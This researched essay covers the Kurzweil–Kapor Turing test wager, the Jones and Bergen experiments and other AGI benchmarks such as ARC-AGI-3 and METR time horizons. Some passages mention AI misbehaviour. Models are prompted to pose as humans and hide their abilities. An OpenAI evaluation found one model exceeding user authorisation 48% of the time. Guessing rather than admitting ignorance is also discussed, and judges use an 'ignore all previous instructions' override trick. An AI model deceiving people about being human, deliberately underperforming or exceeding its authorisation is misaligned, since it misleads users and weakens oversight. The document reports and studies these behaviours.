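Kurzweil used the Turing test, rather than a scale of intelligence, to judge when machines would reach human level. He bet money that a machine would pass it by the end of 2029. Language models have since passed a short version of the test that is much easier than the one in the bet.

Turing's proposal grew out of a parlour game in which a judge exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. Turing replaced one of the players with a machine. He argued that if judges couldn't tell the machine from a person, they would have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) points out that he suggested a length of five minutes but didn't say whether the judges should be experts, how much they should know about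 the players beforehand, or what they should gain by being right. As a result, a five-minute chat with a bored student and a two-hour interview with a psychologist could both count as Turing tests.

### The wager between Kurzweil and Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, agreed on a much more exact version of the test, and Kapor bet that no machine would pass it by 2029. This was the first bet in the Long Now Foundation's register of long-term bets. The register entry, Kapor and Kurzweil's *Bet 1*, gives the stake as $20,000, which goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. *Wanna Bet?* (Baer, Baker and colleagues, 2002) gives it as $10,000, which is apparently each man's share.

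*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules. A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each serve on it or nominate someone in their place, and those two members choose the third. A test session has at least three trials. For each trial, the committee picks three judges and three human participants, called foils, whom the judges must not know personally or by reputation. Each judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text message for two hours apiece, so a trial takes 24 hours of interviews.

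The judges and foils must be people who are unenhanced by the standards of 2001, which rules out brain implants and help from another computer. The machine can use any technology except living neurons. The foils and the machine should try to seem as human as possible, and each may invent a life story.

The machine has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
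- Each judge also ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The machine's median rank, the middle one of its three, must equal or exceed the median rank of at least two of the foils.

Suppose that in two different trials judges A and B decide that the machine is human, while judge C spots it. The machine has then met the first condition both times. The judges' rankings might look like this:

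| Trial | Candidate | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Machine | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| | Foil 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| | Foil 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| | Foil 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Fail | Machine | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| | Foil 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| | Foil 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| | Foil 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the upper trial the machine ties with foil 2 and beats foil 3, so it passes. In the lower trial it gets the same votes and median rank, but it beats only foil 3, so it fails. The ranking condition stops a machine from passing just because the judges call nearly everybody human.

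The rules don't say how many of the three or more trials the machine must pass, and this could easily decide the bet. If judges had no idea which candidate was the machine, its rank would be random, and it would meet the ranking condition in somewhat more than half of all trials. A perfect imitation of a person would therefore have a good chance of passing at least one of three trials, but could easily fall short of passing all three.

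### Kapor's argument

Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, argued that a machine could not talk like a person because it lacked human experience. People have bodies, they perceive and act on their surroundings, and their emotions shape what they can think, and they talk to one another about all of this. He thought a machine without such experiences could not fool a smart judge who kept asking about them.

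Kapor's more specific argument was about learning. Kurzweil expected a machine to pick up most of its knowledge by reading. Kapor replied that people learn mainly from experience and that book learning builds on that experience. He argued that much of what people know about physical things, perception and feelings is tacit, meaning that they can't fully put it into words, so nobody has written it down for a machine to read. Kapor could imagine a computer getting a perfect score on a university entrance exam, but he thought a judge would expose it through the things it had no way to learn.

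Kurzweil (2002), in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, called the point about book learning Kapor's most compelling argument. He answered that machines would also have bodies, real or virtual, and would learn by dealing with people directly and by watching them interact online. He agreed that responding well to emotion is the most complex thing people do, but saw no reason engineers could not work out how the brain does it. The test measures performance rather than consciousness, so to pass, a machine would have to reflect on itself and discuss the results, whether or not it felt anything.

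Kapor and Kurzweil both seem to have underestimated what a machine can learn from text. Language models learned without bodies, real or virtual, yet they describe bodily experience fluently because people have written so much about it. Kapor may still be right that some human knowledge is missing from that writing, but this would win him the bet only if judges could detect the gap in a typed conversation.

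### The Jones and Bergen experiment

The best evidence on whether AI can pass the Turing test is a study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists who worked together at the University of California San Diego. They released it in 2025, and a journal published an extended version in May 2026. Each judge used a split screen to chat with a person and an AI system at the same time for at most five minutes, then had to say which was the person. Judges who couldn't tell them apart would choose the AI about half the time.

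Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students, and another 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants took turns as judges and as the humans being judged. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, typically with eight messages each.

Jones and Bergen tested the language models GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI and Llama 3.1 from Meta. They also included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules, to check whether judges were just guessing. The minimal instructions told a model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge it was human, and gave it some background such as recent news. The persona instructions also told it to act like a young, introverted person who was familiar with internet culture and tended to use slang.

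The table gives the share of games in which the judge took the AI for the human.

| System | Instructions | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | Minimal | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 17% | 25% | 21% |

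When GPT-4.5 used the persona, judges picked it as the human over the real person almost three times out of four. They picked Llama about as often as the people it competed against. By contrast, judges in earlier three-party tests had correctly identified older language models as machines more than 90% of the time.

The judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of them. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective at exposing the machine, probably because the models' training text is full of descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. This counts against Kapor's expectation that such quintessentially human topics would give a machine away, at least within five minutes. Judges did best when they typed nonsense or tried a standard trick such as telling the other party to ignore all previous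 instructions.

The persona also matters. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and reasoning ability under both sets of instructions, but its score doubled when they described how to come across, so much of what the judges responded to must have been manner. GPT-4o scored no better than ELIZA despite being far more capable, so a low score says very little about a system's intelligence. Jones and Bergen reply that superficial things can make a model fail but can't be enough to make it succeed, since it has to seem more human than a real person who is also trying. That is a reasonable point about fluent conversation, but it doesn't show that the model could do the other things an average adult can do.

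### Longer tests, and the distance to the wager

Five minutes is not long, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 15 minutes, 205 new participants from Prolific and 396 games. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Even with the extra time, judges took GPT-5 for the human 59% of the time, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%. The extra time may have helped them a little, since GPT-5's score is well below the 76% that GPT-4.5 achieved with the same kind of participants, but the change of model makes that hard to know.

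Jones and Bergen left tests of an hour or more, and tests with expert judges, to future work, and nobody seems to have published one since. The largest recent study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, October 2026), instead covered six tasks, including conversation, captioning images and naming colours. It included 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges.

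The wager is harder in several ways:

| | Wager | Jones and Bergen |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two hours with each candidate | 5 or 15 minutes, shared between two candidates |
| Judges | Three, whom the committee selects | Students and paid online participants |
| Humans | Three, unknown to the judges | One, from the same pool as the judge |
| Decision | A verdict on each of four candidates, and a ranking | A choice between two |
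| To pass | Fool two judges of three, and rank level with or above two foils | Judges choose the AI about as often as the person, or more often |
| Repetition | At least three trials | Hundreds of games |

Time is probably the most important difference. Conversations in the 15-minute games had a median of 22 messages, so two hours at the same pace would allow about 175. A judge could teach the candidate an invented game and then change its rules, or return to a detail from 90 minutes earlier to check whether the candidate's story still matched. This would test learning and consistency, which small talk hardly does.

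Better judges would also matter, but it is unclear how much. Participants in the experiment who knew about language models or often used chatbots were not noticeably more accurate. But the committee includes Kapor or his nominee, who would presumably look for judges who know the tricks that worked.

The number of human participants matters less than it might seem, because a machine that beats a randomly chosen person in most comparisons should also rank well among three. GPT-4.5 would probably have met both of the wager's conditions if its advantage had lasted for two hours against skilled judges, but nobody has shown that the advantage would have lasted.

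### The state of the bet

The bet is still open, and its page shows no winner. Kurzweil or any committee member can call for an early session if they raise the money for it, but the foundation does not have to run more than two early sessions before the final one in 2029.

The most recent public forecasts available are about a year old. In October 2025, 525 people on the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance at 85% on a question by Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* Bettors on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, were less confident. *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60% in July 2025, and a similar market, shown on the page for *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version of the Turing test?*, stood at 52% that November.

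The terms may explain part of the difference. The 60% market pays out for Kurzweil only if the Long Now Foundation announces that he has won, so its traders also have to consider whether anyone will enter a suitable machine and how the committee will behave. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) is not tied to the bet's particular rules. In October 2025 its median answer was 10 May 2029, close to the bet's deadline, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033.

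### Machines that have to play dumb

A machine can fail the Turing test by showing more ability than a person would. In the experiment, some of the most accurate verdicts came from judges who noticed that one party lacked knowledge. One judge explained, "They didn't know something that any AI should know." To pass, a machine therefore has to hide most of what it can do, type slowly and make plausible mistakes. Jones calls the test "a game about lying". In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models won because they made the kinds of mistakes people make, and he thinks the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

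Kurzweil saw part of this problem in 2002. The human foils can talk about their own lives, but the machine has to invent a life and defend it for hours, which most people would find difficult. He concluded that a machine would have to surpass human intelligence to pass for a human. If so, machines could reach human level well before he wins the bet.

Passing the test also requires a model to pretend to be human, which is an odd thing to ask of a commercial product. AI companies generally train their assistants to say that they are AI, and Jones and Bergen expect that a model without any prompt would fail for that reason. One commenter on Manifold's *AGI When?* predicts that nobody will ever train an AI to lie as thoroughly as the test requires, so Kurzweil should lose under the literal terms of the bet. The commenter adds that Kapor might still concede if he decided that AI was clever enough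 and failed only because it was too honest.

This prediction looks too strong. About a paragraph of instructions was enough to make GPT-4.5 pose as a young introvert, regardless of its normal training. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 and retrain it, and Kurzweil's side is free to enter a machine built for the test. Maintaining a persona for two hours would take more work, but developers know how to do that kind of work. Kurzweil and Kapor can also amend the rules if they turn out to conflict with Turing's aim of detecting human-level intelligence. They would have good reason to do so if a machine failed only because it was obviously cleverer than the human foils.

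A failure would therefore be weak evidence against human-level AI. A pass under the wager's rules would be much stronger evidence for it, because two hours of hostile questions can cover a great deal of what an educated adult knows and can learn. Kurzweil claimed that no set of tricks could get a machine through a properly designed test. That is more plausible for his own version than for five minutes of chat. But the test is entirely in text, so it can't show whether a machine could look after a child or hold a job for a year. It also can't prove that the machine understands anything, as the Chinese Room argument is meant to show.

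### Feigenbaum's expert test

Edward Feigenbaum's version removes some of these difficulties. A leading scientist questions a computer and an equally eminent colleague, asking for explanations, solutions and theories in a field both scientists know thoroughly, and tries to tell which is the computer. Small talk and slang don't help the machine pass, and it doesn't have to pretend to have had a childhood. It has to reason as well as the best people in the field, and to do so in three fields, so a program specialised in one is not enough.

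Passing for a member of the National Academy in even one field is a more demanding test of reasoning than Turing's, but a narrower one. A machine could pass it and still be very bad at comforting a friend. It would also measure something different from Kurzweil's original standard, since very few educated adults could pass it.

The proofs and diagnoses of 2026 suggest that the best systems could now do well on the substance of the test in some fields. They don't amount to a pass, because nobody was trying to tell the machine from a human colleague. Microsoft's study compared AI with doctors on the same cases, but it scored the diagnoses without asking anyone to guess who had made them. Scoring the answers may be the better method. When the judge's task is to spot the machine, an answer that is too fast or too good gives it away, so a system that solved an open problem on request would fail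 Feigenbaum's test because its answer would reveal it as a machine. Having the judge mark the answers without knowing or guessing whose they are avoids this problem.

### Premature announcements

In 2005, Kurzweil predicted that people would claim prematurely that a machine had passed the Turing test, and that consensus would come later. This began to come true in June 2014, when the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed by convincing 33% of the judges that it was human. Knibbs explains in *Did someone win $20,000 over a 12-year-old bet* that the organisers counted anything above 30% in five-minute conversations as a pass. Turing had given that figure in his paper as a forecast of how well machines would do by about 2000, not as a pass mark.

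Kurzweil had a $20,000 bet on the question and could have claimed victory, but he declined to in a statement reprinted by Integral Options (2014). In *Response by Ray Kurzweil to the announcement of chatbot passing the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2014), he pointed to the page of his book that had anticipated such announcements. He also published a transcript of his own unimpressive chat with Goostman and, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), expected a long period of dubious claims.

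The claims about GPT-4.5 are much stronger than those about Goostman. Goostman posed as a 13-year-old from Ukraine, which excused its bad English and the gaps in its knowledge, and most judges still caught it. GPT-4.5 also benefited from a youthful persona, but it beat real people in direct comparison, in two separate groups. Rao (2026) reported the result in June under the title *AI has passed the Turing test*, which is fair for the standard short test. But one reader of *Large language models pass the Turing test*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought the result should not count yet, and it clearly doesn't meet the terms of the wager.

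Kurzweil's prediction fits these events, but it would fit almost any outcome. If critics reject a claim that a machine has passed the test, the claim can be called premature, and if they keep rejecting such claims for years, that can be called the delay he expected. We therefore can't use the prediction to determine in 2026 whether machines crossed the threshold some time ago or have yet to cross it. The wager is more useful here because it has a deadline, a procedure and three people to decide the result.

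He also assumed that people who accepted a pass would accept that machines had reached human level, which is now less likely. Jones and Bergen believe that models pass but doubt that the test directly measures intelligence. Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, considers the traditional test unreliable for detecting AGI and proposes a replacement. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), which discusses an article in *Science*, states that the test was largely abandoned as a formal benchmark years ago. If a machine wins Kurzweil his bet in 2029, many researchers will probably agree that he won but still deny that strong AI has arrived.

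## What other tests of general ability show

A typed conversation covers only part of what people can do, and a machine may have to hide its strengths to pass for a person. Researchers have therefore proposed many other tests of whether a system has reached human level. GPT-6 Astra, the model behind the September declarations, gets nearly full marks on some of them, but on others the best models still perform worse than a competent employee.

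### Google DeepMind's levels

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a scheme called Levels of AGI. As AGI Society notes, it separates the breadth of a system's abilities from how well the system performs. A system is either narrow or general, and it also has one of six levels of performance:

| Level | Name | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | Ordinary software |
| 1 | Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
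| 2 | Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| 3 | Expert | At least as good as the top 10% of skilled adults |
| 4 | Virtuoso | At least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults |
| 5 | Superhuman | Better than everyone |

"Skilled" means having the skill in question, so a system that writes English is compared only with people who are fluent in it. To count as competent AGI, a system must reach level 2 on most cognitive tasks. In 2023 the researchers put ChatGPT at level 1 among general systems and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, at level 5 among narrow ones.

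The scheme helps explain why some people thought AGI had arrived years before Astra. According to Musser, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Their argument is about breadth, and a model can have breadth even if it performs at a low level.

Nobody can calculate Astra's level, because the scheme doesn't specify which tasks count. Astra is well above level 2 in mathematics. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. But whether it is competent at *most* cognitive tasks depends on which tasks are included.

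The 2026 framework by Burnell and colleagues, also from Google DeepMind, comes closer to providing one. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese-language article about Astra and the meaning of AGI, reports that the framework divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Testers compare a system with ordinary people on each faculty and present the results as a profile.

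Under this framework, current models outperform most people in mathematics, factual recall and pattern recognition, but lag behind in learning from new experience, keeping track of a long conversation and reading social situations. Google DeepMind has offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties where tests are most lacking, so a complete profile of Astra is not yet possible.

### How an average can hide a zero

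*A Definition of AGI*, which has 33 authors led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, produces a single score. It starts from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human abilities behind nearly all major IQ tests, and adapts human tests to measure ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and 100% means matching a well-educated adult. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

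GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, which its average score does not show. A system with nine perfect scores and one zero would average 90%, which sounds almost human. But a person who could not form new memories would be unable to learn a new job, however clever they were.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a general intelligence has to be adequate at everything essential, because abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and lasting learning needs long-term memory. Fourati therefore replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages. If the *n* scores are *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>*n*</sub>, each between 0 and 1, the formula is:

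AGI<sub>*p*</sub> = ((*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + … + *s*<sub>*n*</sub><sup>*p*</sup>) / *n*)<sup>1/*p*</sup>

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lowering *p* gives the weakest scores more influence. At 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. At −1 it becomes the harmonic mean, which weak scores pull down even further. Fourati's final score averages the results for every *p* from −1 to 1.

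| | Ordinary average (*p* = 1) | *p* = 0.5 | Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

(Fourati's ordinary average for GPT-5 is a point higher than the 57% that Hendrycks and colleagues now give.)

The geometric mean in the table, 16%, should be zero, because one of GPT-5's ten scores is zero. It is positive only because Fourati replaces every zero with one-millionth to keep the calculation from failing. Replacing zeros with one-thousandth instead would raise it to about 31%. The final score depends much less on this choice, and would still be about 22% with no replacement.

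A bigger problem is that the formula treats all ten abilities as equally indispensable. By Fourati's method, a system with nine perfect scores and a zero gets about 38%. That seems reasonable if the zero is for memory, but hearing is also one of the ten abilities, so a deaf adult with nine perfect scores would get the same 38%. Being deaf doesn't mean lacking general intelligence. Fourati is right that some gaps are disqualifying, but someone has to judge which ones, because averaging the scores can't identify them.

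Fourati also points out that versions of GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support because it rests on two numbers for one model happening to be close. GPT-6 has since scored 95% on ARC-AGI-2, but nobody seems to have published its scores on the ten abilities for comparison. In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still showed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

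The geometric mean can change a lot when only one ability improves. Fourati considers a case in which GPT-5's score for storing memories rises from 0% to 30% and its other scores stay the same. The ordinary average would rise by three percentage points, while the geometric mean would jump from 16% to about 55%.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of remembering

ARC-AGI-3 comes from the ARC Prize Foundation and follows Chollet's idea that intelligence is efficiency in learning new skills. It puts the player into an unfamiliar turn-based game with no instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation first tried the games on about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. People can solve every game. The human baseline for each level is the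 median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

Models did extremely badly on ARC-AGI-3 at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Astra then scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another.

The two setups differ in what the model retains during a game, which the testing software runs as a series of requests. In ARC Prize's standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write and loses the rest of its reasoning between requests. OpenAI's adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses older material when the record gets too long.

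Astra's results at different settings for how much it reasons show how much this matters:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter and reasoning switched off, Astra scored 34 points higher than in the standard setup at maximum effort. It was also cheaper to run. The 99.9% result cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7%.

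TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes news reports, including TNW's own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Only the 7.8% came from the standard setup, so part of the apparent gain came from the change in test conditions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how large this effect could be. With those settings enabled, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under official conditions. In the standard setup, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement on Sol's 7.8%.

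The adapter seems the better choice for comparing Astra with people, because the human players could remember what they had been thinking. ARC Prize also has a good reason to keep the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models. It also thinks that a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after machines could finish the games. Astra also invented a compact notation to track each game, recording the positions of the controls, the lengths of moving parts and the order of planned moves.

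ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It called Astra a step change but did not claim it was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The adapter also preserves what Astra learns only until the game ends, so the results don't show that Astra could spend a month learning a job and still know it afterwards.

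Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, all from November 2026. It doesn't specify the setup for each score, though its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the adapter result. The test no longer distinguishes between the leading models, but it still separates them from weaker ones. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

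### How long a task AI can finish

The nonprofit METR measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do more than a hundred tasks, and records how long they take. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. If the curve passes through 50% at two hours, the agent has a 50% time horizon of two hours. The agent usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

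Demanding more reliability shortens the horizon considerably. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Most employers would be unhappy with somebody who failed one time in five at jobs lasting 25 minutes. If the same curve continued, the horizon at 99% would be about half a minute. This is only a rough illustration, because METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, and measuring one would take many more tasks, including very short ones.

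The 50% success rate in a 50% horizon is also an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. That pattern suggests gaps in particular skills as well as random errors.

By early 2026 the best models were becoming too good for METR's tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Huxiu's article gives GPT-6 a horizon of 12 hours at 50% but only 70 minutes at 80%, though both figures appear to belong to Opus 4.6. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

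*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon of the leading models doubles every 3.6 months. Faisal doesn't give the success rate for the one-week figure. The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, because having experts spend weeks on a test is expensive.

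Independent statisticians have found the trend more reliable than the exact horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's earlier data with different assumptions about how long tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that size, a measured horizon of one 40-hour week could really be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

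Equal steps on METR's chart are not equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, but that difficulty rises steadily for longer tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes recent progress more impressive than early progress.

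The larger limitation is the kind of task METR uses. Its tasks have clear instructions, need no background knowledge of a project, and mostly have answers that a program can check. The human professionals are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. METR expects time horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

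METR added tasks that depend on judgement in its November update. In one, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal adds that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

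### Real work

The best evidence on whether AI can do a job comes from giving it tasks from that job. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong of the research institute Epoch AI gave six models tasks from the institute's own work. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, though two of them, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

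OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) studies how the company's agents do on its internal research tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but at only 25% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. The success rate varied by a factor of about three even though all the tasks were computer work at one company.

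In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam, an author and investor, compares such internal figures with METR's. He puts the 80% horizon for real research tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine and six hours.

These ratios are uncertain, partly because Naam extrapolated the METR figures from a general index of capability rather than measuring the models on METR's tasks. Some company assignments may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses, which would make any worker's horizon look shorter. But OpenAI's own results also suggest that agents have shorter horizons on real work than on METR's tasks. If agents finish 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, their 50% horizon on real work is probably around two hours, a small fraction of the working week that Astra manages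 on METR's tests.

Astra's results on standard tests of computer work are in between. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary software, and took about 40 minutes per task. Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. AGI Society also lists Astra's scores on two other tests of agents, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

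Running a business takes many kinds of judgement at once. Huxiu describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran on its own. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved leave requests indiscriminately, and lost $62,000 in the first four months. New human shopkeepers lose money too, so one shop proves little, but an experienced manager would not have made those mistakes.

### Knowing when to stop

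Most of these scores don't measure what a system does when it can't do the task. Astra, using tools, scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Its score would be the same whether it admitted ignorance on the other 42.8% or invented an answer to each. Admitting ignorance would be far more useful to a user who can't check the answers, because they would know to ask someone else rather than risk being misled by a confident guess.

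A test could measure a system's guessing rate by dividing its wrong answers by all the questions it didn't get right. A system that answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30 would have a guessing rate of 25%. A system that also answers 60 correctly but gets the other 40 wrong would have the same accuracy and a guessing rate of 100%.

Some evidence suggests that Astra handles its limits better than earlier models do. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what the user had authorised. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. Huxiu also describes an OpenAI demonstration in which a user who was changing careers asked for a job-search website. The earlier model worked for more than 13 minutes and delivered one, while Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person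 wanted to move into. Astra was clearly right to ask, although a company's own demonstration isn't strong evidence.

### Physical skill

Kurzweil counted physical skill as part of intelligence, but almost none of these tests measure it. Levels of AGI covers only cognitive tasks, ARC-AGI-3 consists of games on a screen, and METR's tasks require only a computer.

Other proposals do require a body. For example, AGI Society includes the coffee test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot has to go into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The robot has to find the kitchen, recognise a machine it may never have seen, and handle cups and water without breaking or spilling anything. A high score for using spreadsheets is no evidence that Astra could control a robot well enough to do that.

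Driving is one of the few physical skills on which machines have been directly compared with humans. Driving a car and cleaning a house were both on signs still on the wall in Kurzweil's cartoon. AGI Society points to research by Waymo, which operates driverless cars and compares their crash rates with those of human drivers. But Waymo's system is built for driving, so even a perfect safety record would not show that one machine can match a person's range of abilities.

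### AGI as a contract term

OpenAI's charter, quoted in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026), defines AGI by its effect on work rather than by its abilities: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." This is close to what many people care about, but it is hard to turn into a test.

"Most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages. If desk jobs employed 45% of workers but paid 55% of wages, an AI that outperformed people at every desk job would meet the definition by wages but not by jobs. "Outperform" could mean doing better work, or doing slightly worse work much more cheaply. The definition also doesn't exclude physical jobs, so nursing, building and cooking count. Astra doesn't seem to meet it on any of these readings, given that the models in Hong's study could not meet one research institute's standard for its own desk work.

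For several years this vague term had legal force. Huxiu reports that Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and another $10 billion in 2023, and received exclusive rights to sell its models. But OpenAI insisted that if its board declared that the company had achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its rights to any technology developed after that point. OpenAI reasoned that AGI would be too important for one company to own, since it had promised that AGI would benefit all of humanity.

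OpenAI's contract with Microsoft never clearly defined AGI, which gave OpenAI's board a great deal of power over its largest investor. In 2023 the companies added a financial trigger that would end Microsoft's exclusive rights once OpenAI had a system that could generate about $100 billion in profit. Profit is easier to measure but has little to do with general intelligence, since a very good narrow system might earn that much and cheaper competitors might keep a general one from doing so.

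OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, and Microsoft received about 27% of the company. Under the new agreement, OpenAI's board could no longer declare AGI on its own, and an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. In February 2026 the companies confirmed that the definition and the procedure still applied. The panel would have faced every problem described above, and billions of dollars would have depended on which tests it preferred, such as ARC-AGI-3 or Epoch's work tasks.

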